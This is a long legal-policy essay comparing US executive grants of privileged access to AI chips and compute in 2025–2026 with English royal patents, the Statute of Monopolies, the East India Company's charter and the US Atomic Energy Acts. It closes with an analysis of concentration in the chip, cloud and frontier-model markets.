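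The administration collected its 25 percent on the H200 as an import tariff. Trump imposed it on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumers and public bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether the tariff would apply to any chip meant for use in the United States.

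Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the tariff is a licence fee collected at a different point. A Taiwanese-made H200 enters the United States only because BIS requires it to be tested there, and the tariff applies only because the chip is going on to China. On this view, the tariff also falls outside Section 232, since the government created the imports it claims to be adjusting.

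The Congressional Research Service gives the counterargument that the charge and the licence do not match exactly, because the tariff might fall on some chips that stay in the country and would not fall on a chip made in America and sold to China. It found no court decision interpreting the fee ban, and a judge could read "fee" narrowly, as a charge for handling the paperwork. Still, Dong better describes how the scheme works in practice, because Nvidia had no realistic way to use its licences without paying.

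The Constitution also forbids any tax on exports from a state. Congress could repeal its own ban on licence fees, but it could not authorise a tariff that a court considered an export tax.

New evidence about the tariff's purpose emerged on 2 December 2026, when House members questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes Meeks's account of the interview. Meeks said afterwards that Teter had described Trump personally negotiating the government's cut. According to Meeks, Teter had warned that there was no lawful way simply to hand over profits, and the administration then devised the tariff. This is a political opponent's summary of a private interview, and a transcript would be much stronger evidence. If the summary is accurate, it greatly weakens the claim that the tariff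 was meant to reduce dependence on foreign chips.

Meeks also alleged that the administration tailored the rules to Nvidia and then presented them as industry-wide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. General wording can hide a favour to one company. But AMD obtained large approvals under the same rules, so Nvidia did not end up with a sole right to sell, whatever the drafters intended.

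Every seller pays the same rate, so the charge does not shut anyone out. But the Treasury earns money each time a licensed chip is sold, which gives officials a reason other than security to approve sales.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company without a licence could still get compute by renting time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore, where data centres grew quickly to serve such customers. Since 2023, BIS had barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, but it had not expressly said that this covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes fun of the bureau for now insisting that the ban had covered renting all along.

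The BIS rule released on 16 November 2026 took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold equals about 750 H200s, a hundredth of what one approved buyer could import from Nvidia. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such a customer. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

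This rule raised the value of the licences BIS had already issued, though it gave no one new chips. Approved buyers had only a modest advantage while companies off the list could rent chips, but large rentals now need BIS approval too. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

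The rule also favours American companies in one respect. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports monthly. Large American cloud providers can therefore expand in those countries more easily than local competitors. They get no such exemption for renting to Chinese customers above the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

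WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to do all this, much as Mayer Brown doubted its power over remote use of Fable 5. BIS had supported the bill on remote access, which Congress has still not passed. If a court upheld the rule for rented chips, a directive like Lutnick's would probably be easier to defend too.

### When a permit open to all becomes a privilege

A licence that any applicant can get by meeting published terms is not a grant of exclusive control, even if few companies qualify. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, came close to offering such a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception that allowed any one customer outside the embargoed countries to receive the computing power of roughly 1,700 H200 chips each year. A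 seller could check whether a sale was within the limit without asking an official for a favour.

BIS published conditions for H200 licences as well, but they leave more to officials' judgement. Exporters must certify that the American supply and the buyer's security procedures are both "sufficient", according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Officials can turn an open permit into a privilege without changing the rule, by accepting one company's idea of "sufficient" and querying another's. Because BIS kept its decisions confidential, a disappointed applicant could not compare its treatment with anyone else's.

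Leases of public land raise the same problem. Congress lets the Energy Department lease out land it does not currently need, on terms that the secretary thinks serve national security or the public interest. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites where private developers would build AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

A lease always gives the tenant exclusive use of the land. It does not give the tenant exclusive control over compute if the department advertises the site, publishes how it will score the bids and picks the highest score, because the losing bidders had the same chance and can build elsewhere. The lease does give such control if the site has something scarce that competitors cannot find elsewhere, most likely a quick connection to a large power supply, and the secretary chooses the tenant privately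 or relaxes the terms for one bidder after the competition closes.

Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits uses both a published test and official discretion to define which projects qualify for federal support. A data-centre project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, a test that anyone can apply, or if the secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy designates it. Designation lets a secretary admit a favoured project that fails the published test, so anyone reviewing the programme should ask for a list of the designated projects.

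### Priority orders

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can order a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials could use the act to move an agency or a contractor to the front of the queue at Nvidia or a cloud provider. Other customers would still get their chips, but later, so a priority order normally gives privileged access, which becomes exclusive if the order uses up the whole supply. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before he can control its general distribution in the civilian market.

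In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its Claude model without the company's limits on military use, but it pursued the supply-chain designation instead. Lawyers could argue about whether the act can force a company to supply a product that it does not sell to anyone, such as Claude without those limits. An order for chips would be legally simpler, because Nvidia already sells them and the government would only be changing who receives them first.

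### Government shareholdings

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of just under 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of that money was grants that Intel had been awarded under the CHIPS Act of 2022 but had not yet received. Congress provided for grants, loans, loan guarantees and "other transactions" in that act, and whether "other transactions" include buying shares is open to dispute.

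The government's stake in Intel favours the company over other chipmakers, but it is not by itself a grant of compute, because it does not reserve any chips for the government or keep other customers out of Intel's factories. The government also took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The stake does raise concern about a conflict of interest. Trump said that the 25 percent arrangement for exports to China would extend to Intel, so the government could license the company's sales, take a share of the revenue and profit again as a shareholder. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could legislate on how far export decisions may take revenue or ownership interests into account.

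### Agreements with foreign governments

A president can negotiate a technology partnership under his constitutional power over foreign affairs, but exporting the chips still requires licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress can amend. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips.

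Each authorisation went to a named company with close ties to its government. Other buyers in the same country needed their own licences, so an agreement between two states could give one company a dominant position at home. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the Diffusion Rule would have given most countries a default allocation worth roughly 50,000 H200s, and a government could have received up to double that by making security commitments. Any eligible government could have used that route, whereas a country seeking a negotiated deal has to guess what it would need to offer.

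### Time on state-owned supercomputers

In 2004, Congress required the Energy Department to give researchers from industry, universities and federal agencies access to its leading supercomputers through competition and review of scientific merit. The department awards most of the time on these machines through such competitive programmes. A winning team gets a fixed number of hours and others can apply in the next round, which makes this the least exclusive way of handing out compute. The laboratories' directors allocate a smaller share at their discretion.

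A partnership that the department announced with AMD in October 2025 follows another model. The deal, worth about $1 billion, covers two new machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. The companies involved provide equipment and capital, the department hosts the computers, and the two sides share the computing power. Researchers can compete only for the public share. How exclusive the arrangement is therefore depends on how the computing power is split, whether the companies' share expires, and who gets priority when both sides want to use a machine at once.

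## How legislatures limited royal and chartered monopolies

English monarchs of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had few paid officials and limited powers to tax without Parliament, so they often paid with privileges instead of money, as the Energy Department did in its deal with AMD. Many of these bargains created chartered monopolies, which were sole rights to a trade that the state legally granted and enforced against everyone else. Parliament took more than fifty years to pass a general law against them, and far longer to open the trade of the largest company that held one.

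### What a royal patent gave its holder

The usual instrument was the letters patent, an open letter under the monarch's seal. Nachbar, in *Monopoly, Mercantilism, and Intellectual Property*, sorts the patents that dealt with trade into four kinds:

- sole use of an invention, or of a craft that the holder had brought to England from abroad
- an exemption from a statute, which let the holder do something the law forbade, such as exporting wool
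- power to supervise a trade, such as Sir Walter Raleigh's sole authority to license taverns and the sale of wine
- a plain monopoly over a trade that already existed, such as making playing cards.

The last kind looks most like a monopoly, but Nachbar points out that a holder could make the same profit from any of them. If only one person is exempt from an import ban, he is the only lawful importer. Someone with the power to license producers can charge them nearly everything they would have earned. Lutnick's exemption for trusted partners resembles the exemptions of Elizabeth I's time, when courtiers also knew that the power to approve access was valuable.

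Monarchs issued patents to raise money, to reward servants without paying them, and to pursue policy aims. *Patent Policy in Early Modern England* (Dent 2006) describes a 1561 patent for white soap that required the foreign makers to employ at least two native workers, and another patent that required the holder to teach apprentices to make sailcloth. Patents also substituted for missing government departments. When the Crown had no inspectors to enforce a statute, it could let a private person collect the fines.

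Control of a trade could also give the crown control of what people read. In 1621 James I gave two booksellers, Nicholas Bourne and Nathaniel Butter, a monopoly on printed news, on condition that a royal official read it before publication. *Commentary on the Statute of Monopolies 1624* (Deazley, 2008) treats this as one of several ways James tried to control the press. The king could take the business away, as James's son Charles I did in 1632, so the booksellers had good reason to obey.

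### The Commons and the courts, 1571 to 1603

In 1571 an MP named Bell suggested that people would more willingly pay the subsidy, a tax Parliament voted to the Crown, if the Queen dealt with the abuse of licences. Three days later she told the House of Commons to spend less time on motions. The Commons complained again in 1597, and she promised that all her patents would be tested under the law. But her Privy Council and the Star Chamber, a court made up largely of councillors, kept hearing patent cases and halted suits in the ordinary courts.

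The Commons took up a bill against monopolies on 20 November 1601, and the subject filled the next five days. According to Nachbar, only Raleigh, who held several patents, said anything in defence of monopolies, and he defended only his own conduct. Members mostly argued about whether to pass a statute or petition Elizabeth. A statute would affect the prerogative, the monarch's power to act without Parliament, and it might achieve nothing because Elizabeth could exempt her patentees from it.

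Elizabeth ended the debate on 25 November. She cancelled some of the most hated patents, let anyone harmed by the others sue in the ordinary courts, and promised that the Council would stop writing letters to help patentees. The Commons voted her a record subsidy within days. She could still issue new patents, however, and no statute bound her successor to keep her promises.

A London haberdasher, Thomas Allen, tested the promise by selling playing cards. Edward Darcy, a groom of the Queen's privy chamber, held the sole right to make, import and sell them for 21 years, at a rent of 100 marks (about £67) a year. He sued Allen and lost. *The Case of Monopolies*, Sir Edward Coke's report of Darcy v Allen, gives the reasons against the patent. A sole seller raises the price, lets the quality fall and puts other craftsmen out of work. The Queen had meant the patent to stop servants and apprentices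 wasting time on cards, but it would make that abuse worse for Darcy's profit. Darcy had no skill in making cards. Another reason was that only Parliament could bar a man from a trade.

The judges' reasons are less certain than the result. Nachbar says that they gave none when they announced their decision, and that Coke's report reads as if they had adopted the most extreme arguments against monopolies. Coke had himself argued the case for Darcy, as Attorney General. According to a note printed with the report, the judges did not address the question of imports.

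The case also had little immediate effect. Coke did not publish his report until 1614, and when a member of that year's Parliament listed precedents against royal monopolies, he left Darcy v Allen out. In his *Book of Bounty* of 1610, James I had declared monopolies illegal and promised to grant no more, but he kept granting them. He dissolved the 1614 Parliament after two months without getting a subsidy, which left him free of parliamentary complaint but even more dependent on other sources of money, including patents. When he had to call Parliament again in 1621, it impeached two notorious patentees, Giles Mompesson and Francis Michell. The Commons passed a bill against monopolies, but the Lords rejected it. Getting a statute took another Parliament and the prospect of a war with Spain that the Crown could not pay for alone.

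### The Statute of Monopolies as a piece of drafting

James I approved the Statute of Monopolies in May 1624, though many law books date it to 1623. Coke, who had once argued for Darcy's patent, drafted it. Parliament opened the statute (*English Statute of Monopolies of 1623*) by reminding James of his own declaration of 1610, which must have made it awkward for him to object.

The first section voided every grant, past or future, "for the sole buying, selling, making, working, or using of anything" in England and Wales. It listed commissions, licences, charters and letters patent, so that renaming the document would not save the grant. It also covered exemptions from statutes, which addressed the fear of 1601, and voided proclamations, warrants and any other acts that tended to strengthen or encourage a monopoly. That would have included a Council letter asking magistrates to help a patentee,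 even though the letter itself granted nothing.

Parliament did not define "monopoly". According to *Generally Inconvenient* (Dent, 2009), the Lords had asked for a definition, and Coke replied that definitions in law were most dangerous. His concern was reasonable, because a definition can help people find ways around it. But the lack of one also let judges decide later that a grant they considered useful was not a monopoly.

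The second section required courts to judge all such grants by the common law "and not otherwise", which was aimed at the Council and the Star Chamber. The fourth let anyone whom a monopoly had hindered sue the person who had hindered him, rather than the king, for three times his losses and double his legal costs. Elizabeth had promised to stop interfering in these cases, and the statute now made interference punishable. Anyone, including an official, who used an order or warrant from outside the court to delay a suit faced the penalties of praemunire, an old offence punishable by imprisonment and the loss of all property.

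This protection was strong in law, but it led to few lawsuits. Nachbar counts only a handful of monopoly cases that reached the common-law courts in the eighty years after Darcy v Allen. Parliament repealed the sections on courts and damages in 1969, according to the notes to the official text of the *Statute of Monopolies 1623*.

The exception for inventions allowed patents of up to fourteen years for a manufacture that nobody else in England was using. Deazley notes that existing invention patents fell under a separate provision and could run for up to 21 years. New patents also could not raise prices at home, hurt trade or be "generally inconvenient". The statute left these patents with whatever force they would have had without it, so inventors gained no right to a patent and a court could still reject a bad one.

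Parliament used the same wording to except corporations, guilds and companies of merchants, but set no time limit and no test of price or novelty. Under Charles I, the Crown used this exception to grant monopolies to companies instead of individuals, and Dent reports that the Company of Card Makers obtained the monopoly that Darcy had lost. Some promoters apparently avoided the statute by calling a monopoly an "office", because Parliament had also excepted patents that created offices.

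Parliament included a few exceptions in the statute only to win votes. Sir Robert Mansell kept his glass patent because the Lords would not pass the bill without his exception, and other clauses protected alum mines, Newcastle's coal traders and the making of smalt, a blue pigment. The statute also did not affect anything Parliament itself had granted or confirmed.

The military exception covered saltpetre, gunpowder, cannon and shot. Deazley explains it as a way to leave the Crown free to manage the defence of the realm. Parliament set no time limit on this exception either, but seventeen years later it reversed the exception for gunpowder. Parliament complained in the *Gunpowder Act 1640*, which took effect in 1641, that restrictions on making and importing powder had raised the price, ruined powder works and left merchant ships exposed to pirates. The Act opened both activities to everyone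 and made anyone who enforced a contrary patent liable to the penalties of praemunire. Parliament was quarrelling bitterly with Charles at the time, so its account of the harm is hardly neutral. Still, a monopoly justified by national defence could plausibly leave the country short of gunpowder, and the original exception had not provided for any review.

### Whether Parliament was defending free trade

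Dent thinks many of the grants were sensible policy, although lawyers often tell this story as a victory of Parliament and the common law over greedy monarchs. Dent cites the economic historian W. R. Scott, who found most of the patents that members attacked in 1601 defensible and the debate full of reckless statements. For instance, members complained that a patent had made drinking glasses more expensive, but they were comparing cheap imports with glasses from a new English industry that the Crown was trying to establish.

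The conditions in the patents are fairly good evidence of the Crown's aims but much weaker evidence of the results. Some of the figures also come from people with something to gain, such as the applicant for a monopoly on making paper who promised work for seven or eight thousand people.

Dent also doubts that the public was angry. He found only one specific comment, from the minister Robert Cecil, who had heard someone in the street bless those who were working to overthrow "these monopolies". The complaints in the Commons often came from trades and ports with their own interests to protect. Merchants in ports such as Bristol wanted the business of the London companies, while some members of the Commons represented those companies. That division helps explain why the statute was strict with individual patentees but lenient with corporations. The complaints could still be true, since people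 who lose business to a monopoly are usually the first to notice the harm it does.

Nachbar also argues, more importantly for anyone who wants to use these events as precedents, that neither established a general right against monopoly. The judges and the Commons were arguing about who could create trade privileges. In 1610, seven years after Darcy lost, the court of King's Bench upheld a rule that stopped outsiders from trading as candle makers in London, because the rule rested on custom that Parliament had confirmed. Nachbar has not found a case in which a court struck down a trade privilege that a statute supported.

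The right that lawyers called the "liberty of the subject" was also narrow. It protected people in trades they already practised but gave little help to anyone who wanted to enter a new one. A company shut out of a new frontier model would have trouble relying on this right, because nobody had been in the business of using that model before. The English precedents are therefore good authority for a legislature that wants to control executive grants, but they offer little support to an excluded competitor with no statute to rely on.

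### The East India Company and its renewal dates

The statute of 1624 did not reach the East India Company, because it voided monopolies only "within this realm" and also exempted companies of merchants. Elizabeth had chartered the company without Parliament on 31 December 1600, giving it the sole right to English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan for fifteen years. In 1609 James made the charter perpetual, again without Parliament, though the Crown could cancel it on three years' notice if the trade harmed the kingdom.

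In 1685 the East India Company won a suit against an independent trader, Thomas Sandys. Its lawyers argued that the monopoly benefited English trade as a whole. According to Nachbar, the judges agreed and concluded that such a grant was not legally a monopoly. They could reach that conclusion because Coke had refused to define the word.

Parliament took control after the revolution of 1688, which left the Crown much weaker. In 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless an act of Parliament forbade it. Four years later Parliament authorised a group of investors to form a rival to the East India Company in return for lending the government £2 million at 8 percent. The old and new companies had merged by 1709, and the combined company held its monopoly under a statute.

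The statutes set dates after which Parliament could end the monopoly on three years' notice. The company had to bargain with Parliament again around each date, so in practice the dates worked much like an expiry clause, which ends a grant on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

| Year of renewal | What Parliament obtained |
|---|---|
| 1730 | £200,000 and a lower interest rate on the government's debt to the company |
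| 1744 | A loan of £1 million at 3 percent |
| 1793 | 3,000 tons of space a year on the company's ships for private traders |
| 1813 | Trade with India open to other British merchants, except in tea |
| 1833 | An end to the remaining monopoly, on tea and trade with China, and to all the company's commerce |

For most of the eighteenth century, Parliament used its leverage over the East India Company to raise money. That gave ministers a reason to preserve the monopoly, because a company without one would have had little to offer them. Parliament began to demand oversight as well when the company got into trouble. In 1773, when the company needed a loan of £1.4 million to avoid collapse, Parliament made the directors show ministers their correspondence about the government and revenues of India. In 1784 it set up a board of ministers to supervise the company's rule there.

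The 1813 renewal date for the East India Company's charter also helped merchants and manufacturers in Liverpool, Glasgow, Bristol and other towns. They knew years in advance when Parliament would consider the law, and they organised petitions in time for the decision. Without a date, they would have had to persuade Parliament to reopen a settled question, which is harder than influencing a decision it already has to make. The company could not bargain hard because it was again borrowing from the government.

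Even so, the monopoly did not end until 1833, 139 years after the Commons' resolution. By then the company's power came mainly from its army and its rule over much of India rather than from trade, and Parliament let it keep governing until 1858. The shareholders kept a 10.5 percent dividend, funded by Indian taxpayers.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

The US Congress itself created a monopoly over atomic energy, a strategic technology, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It began to open that monopoly in 1954.

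The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon, though companies could run these plants under contract. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Congress wanted to protect the secret of the bomb and to put civilians rather than the army in charge.

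Congress wrote several limits into the monopoly from the start. It set up a joint committee, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". Before licensing any commercial use of atomic energy, the commission had to send Congress a report on the likely effects and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. The commission also had to refuse a licence, or attach conditions, if it might help a private monopoly grow.

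By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb, so the case for secrecy was weaker. President Eisenhower wanted American companies to develop nuclear power, and some companies wanted to own reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them do so under licence. Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission to issue commercial licences "on a nonexclusive basis" and for no more than forty years. Contractors that had run the government's plants had learned things their competitors had not, so Congress also allowed the commission to require owners of important new patents to license them to others. This power initially covered patents applied for within five years of the act.

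These measures only partly opened the technology. The commission still owned the nuclear fuel and leased it to reactor operators until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The government did not sell its uranium enrichment business, which had no domestic competitor, until 1998. Newcomers could legally enter the reactor market, but they lacked the years of experience that General Electric and Westinghouse had as government contractors. Those two companies went on to supply most American reactors.

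The commission also avoided one of the safeguards. Congress had required the Attorney General to review commercial licences for their effect on competition, but only after the commission found that a type of reactor was of "practical value". The commission declined to make that finding and licensed large power stations as research and development projects. Congress closed this loophole in 1970, sixteen years after the act.

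### Which devices worked

Parliament got concessions when the executive or the company needed money from it. Elizabeth gave way in a session when she needed a subsidy, and the East India Company gave way when it needed a renewal or a loan. This method failed in 1614, when James dissolved Parliament and did without its money. A renewal date is more reliable because the monopoly's holder cannot put it off, but it works only if the legislature is willing to refuse renewal, and for decades Parliament was not.

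The general declaration of 1624 ended some practices, but officials kept using the exceptions that drafters had left open. The Crown turned to companies and offices, and the Atomic Energy Commission later turned to research licences. Each exception had a respectable purpose, and officials could use it without breaking the law. Drafters of a similar limit today should assume that officials will try to fit the next grant into the broadest exception, and should put a time limit on that exception too.

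Change came fastest in atomic energy. Congress started to open the monopoly after eight years, while 53 years passed between Bell's complaint and the Statute of Monopolies. Congress had created the atomic energy privilege by statute, so it did not have to fight for the power to change it, and its joint committee already knew the subject. But the president and the companies also wanted the change, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a legislature can act against an unwilling executive.

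Even eight years is a long time for frontier models. OpenAI's partners had a head start of thirteen days, which was too short for any renewal date to affect. Damages like those in the 1624 statute could in principle have affected it, because a person who had lost business could sue after the privilege ended.

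## Deciding whether a privilege comes from government or from the market

Parliament could end the East India Company's monopoly by changing the law, because the law kept other merchants out. But if a legislature today cancels a chip licence or a list of trusted partners, the former holder may still be far ahead because it owns more chips, has more money or signed better contracts. A drafter has to work out how much of the advantage came from the government before choosing a remedy.

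### The market, layer by layer

Analysts compare AI chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second. By this measure, Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent of the computing power that the five leading chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and Huawei about 3 percent. Such figures are rough. In similar estimates from the research institute Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the range for a given chip is typically about twice the bottom.

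A company that needs to buy chips depends on Nvidia even more than it would appear from that share. In 2025, Google was still the only direct customer for its own chips, and Amazon made chips for its own data centres. Excluding Google's and Amazon's chips, Nvidia's share was about 89 percent. Google has since begun to sell its chips to others, and IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports agreements to supply them through Oracle and Crux AI.

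Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. According to *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, written when the H100 was Nvidia's newer chip, Samsung was the only other company making chips that small and powerful. The most advanced factories need lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59.

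Cloud capacity has more suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the world market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to the market research firm Synergy (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, 2026). Amazon had lost three points in a year and Google had gained three. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026).

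Five companies lead in developing models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges of these estimates overlap enough that OpenAI may not have been first. Together the five used about 6 million, perhaps 30 percent of the world's AI compute, so most of it was used for something other than building or running the best-known models.

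### A concentration calculation

Competition authorities often summarise a market by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 called a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Synergy's cloud shares give this result:

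| Provider | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX | 3 | 9 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 76 | 1,342 |

Other companies share the remaining 24 percent. If none of them has more than 4 percent, they add at most 96 points, so the total is between 1,342 and 1,438. By the 2023 standard, the cloud market is not highly concentrated. The same sum for chip design is about 4,800, or about 8,000 excluding Google's and Amazon's chips because outsiders could not buy them.

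The cloud figure is a poor guide to who controls compute. AI accounts for only about a third of the spending it measures, and it leaves out Meta, which owns many chips but has no cloud business. Ownership of compute is more concentrated than cloud revenue and has become more so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the top three cloud providers' share of revenue rising only from 61 to 63 percent between 2023 and 2025, and it was back at 61 percent by late 2026.

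The calculation also counts every company as an independent rival, though many are not. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, which have both invested in it. OpenAI rents from Oracle, CoreWeave and Microsoft, which has also invested in it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to others, and that Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The calculation probably counts some money twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays Amazon for compute.

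If Google took complete control of Anthropic, combining their cloud shares would raise the concentration index by only 64 points, but the number of independent leading developers would fall from five to four. Someone judging a grant should therefore map which companies supply, fund or rent from one another before relying on any single number.

### The market and the charter compared

| | East India Company | Frontier AI and compute in 2026 |
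|---|---|---|
| Source of the right | A royal charter, later a statute | Mostly ownership, contracts and technical skill, with some licences and partner lists on top |
| Legal bar on rivals | Other English subjects could not trade in the company's area | No general bar; export controls shut out some foreign buyers |
| Number of holders | One | Five leading developers, three leading cloud providers, one dominant chip designer |
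| Expiry date | Dates after which Parliament could end the monopoly on notice | None for a market lead; contracts and licences have their own dates |
| Dependence on the state | Needed the monopoly itself, and sometimes loans | Needs export permission and building permits, but little public money |
| Foreign suppliers | Bought goods in Asia, in competition with other European companies | Chips from Taiwan, chip-making machines from the Netherlands |
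| Effect of repeal | Other British merchants could trade | The added privilege ends; chips, capital and contracts stay |

When Parliament opened the India trade in 1813, a Liverpool merchant who already owned a ship could send it there. A company that wants to compete with Google needs no such permission, but it does need chips, electricity, engineers and an enormous amount of money, and repealing a partner list would not provide them. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the data centre for a single frontier training run could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest technology companies were on course to spend $770 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 alone.

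Frontier AI differs from the chartered monopolies in degree, though. The East India Company kept its army and its Indian territories for decades after it lost its trading rights, and General Electric and Westinghouse kept their lead in reactors after Congress ended the government's atomic monopoly. Repeal stops the law from excluding rivals, but it does not take back what the holder built up while they were excluded. Frontier AI developers owe less of their lead to the law, so repeal would remove less of it. Where a grant depends on a legal bar, as a chip licence does, repealing the bar opens the market to rivals, much as ending the Company's monopoly on Indian trade did in 1813.

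Foreign suppliers also limit what repeal can achieve. Congress can decide who receives American chips, much as Parliament could decide which British merchants sailed to Asia, but it cannot order TSMC to build more factories or ASML to sell more machines. If the shortage is in Taiwan, cancelling one American customer's priority only moves other customers up the queue.

### The best case for the analogy

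In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) compare SpaceX with the East India companies but accept from the start that SpaceX's monopoly arose "not by legal fiat". Reusable rockets pay for themselves only if they fly often, and in its early years SpaceX had too few customers. It created its own demand by building Starlink, a satellite internet network that accounted for 72 percent of its launches in 2025. Frequent launches lowered costs and gave its engineers knowledge that rivals could not easily gain. SpaceX's share of the total weight sent into orbit rose from under 10 percent in 2014 to nearly 80 percent in 2025.

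Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that governments tolerate this sort of dominance because they fear falling behind a foreign rival, and become dependent as a result. When Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts in 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX could bargain with the state as the East India Company had, even without a charter.

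The forces behind SpaceX's dominance may also apply to AI. Google looks like the nearest equivalent to SpaceX, since it designs chips, fills its own data centres with them and trains models there. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. SpaceX's share of launches alone would add 6,400 points to a concentration index, more than four times the total for cloud services.

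Marcuzzi and Terzi also suggest that governments demand new conditions with each purchasing contract, as Parliament did each time it renewed the company's charter. That should work better on SpaceX than on an AI developer. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI's whole contract would cover less than two days of its compute spending.

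*The Invisible Charter*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, looks at countries that use frontier models but cannot audit, copy or refuse them. It describes a progression in which a country first relies on a foreign developer's technology, then has its norms set by that developer, and finally loses control over how its own institutions think and decide. The argument applies even without a monopoly, since a country with four foreign suppliers could still be dependent if it needed at least one of them. Its legislature would have no charter to repeal, because its own executive had granted nothing. The paper's proposals, which include a guaranteed right to switch suppliers, fit that situation better than repeal does.

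The historian William Dalrymple is more concerned with political influence. In a New York Times essay that DT Next republished as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, he notes that around 40 percent of members of Parliament owned East India Company shares, and he compares this with the $36 million that the biggest technology companies spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. This seems the most useful part of the analogy for a legislature, because a company with that kind of influence might obtain new privileges, or block the repeal of old ones, even if it first gained its lead in the market.

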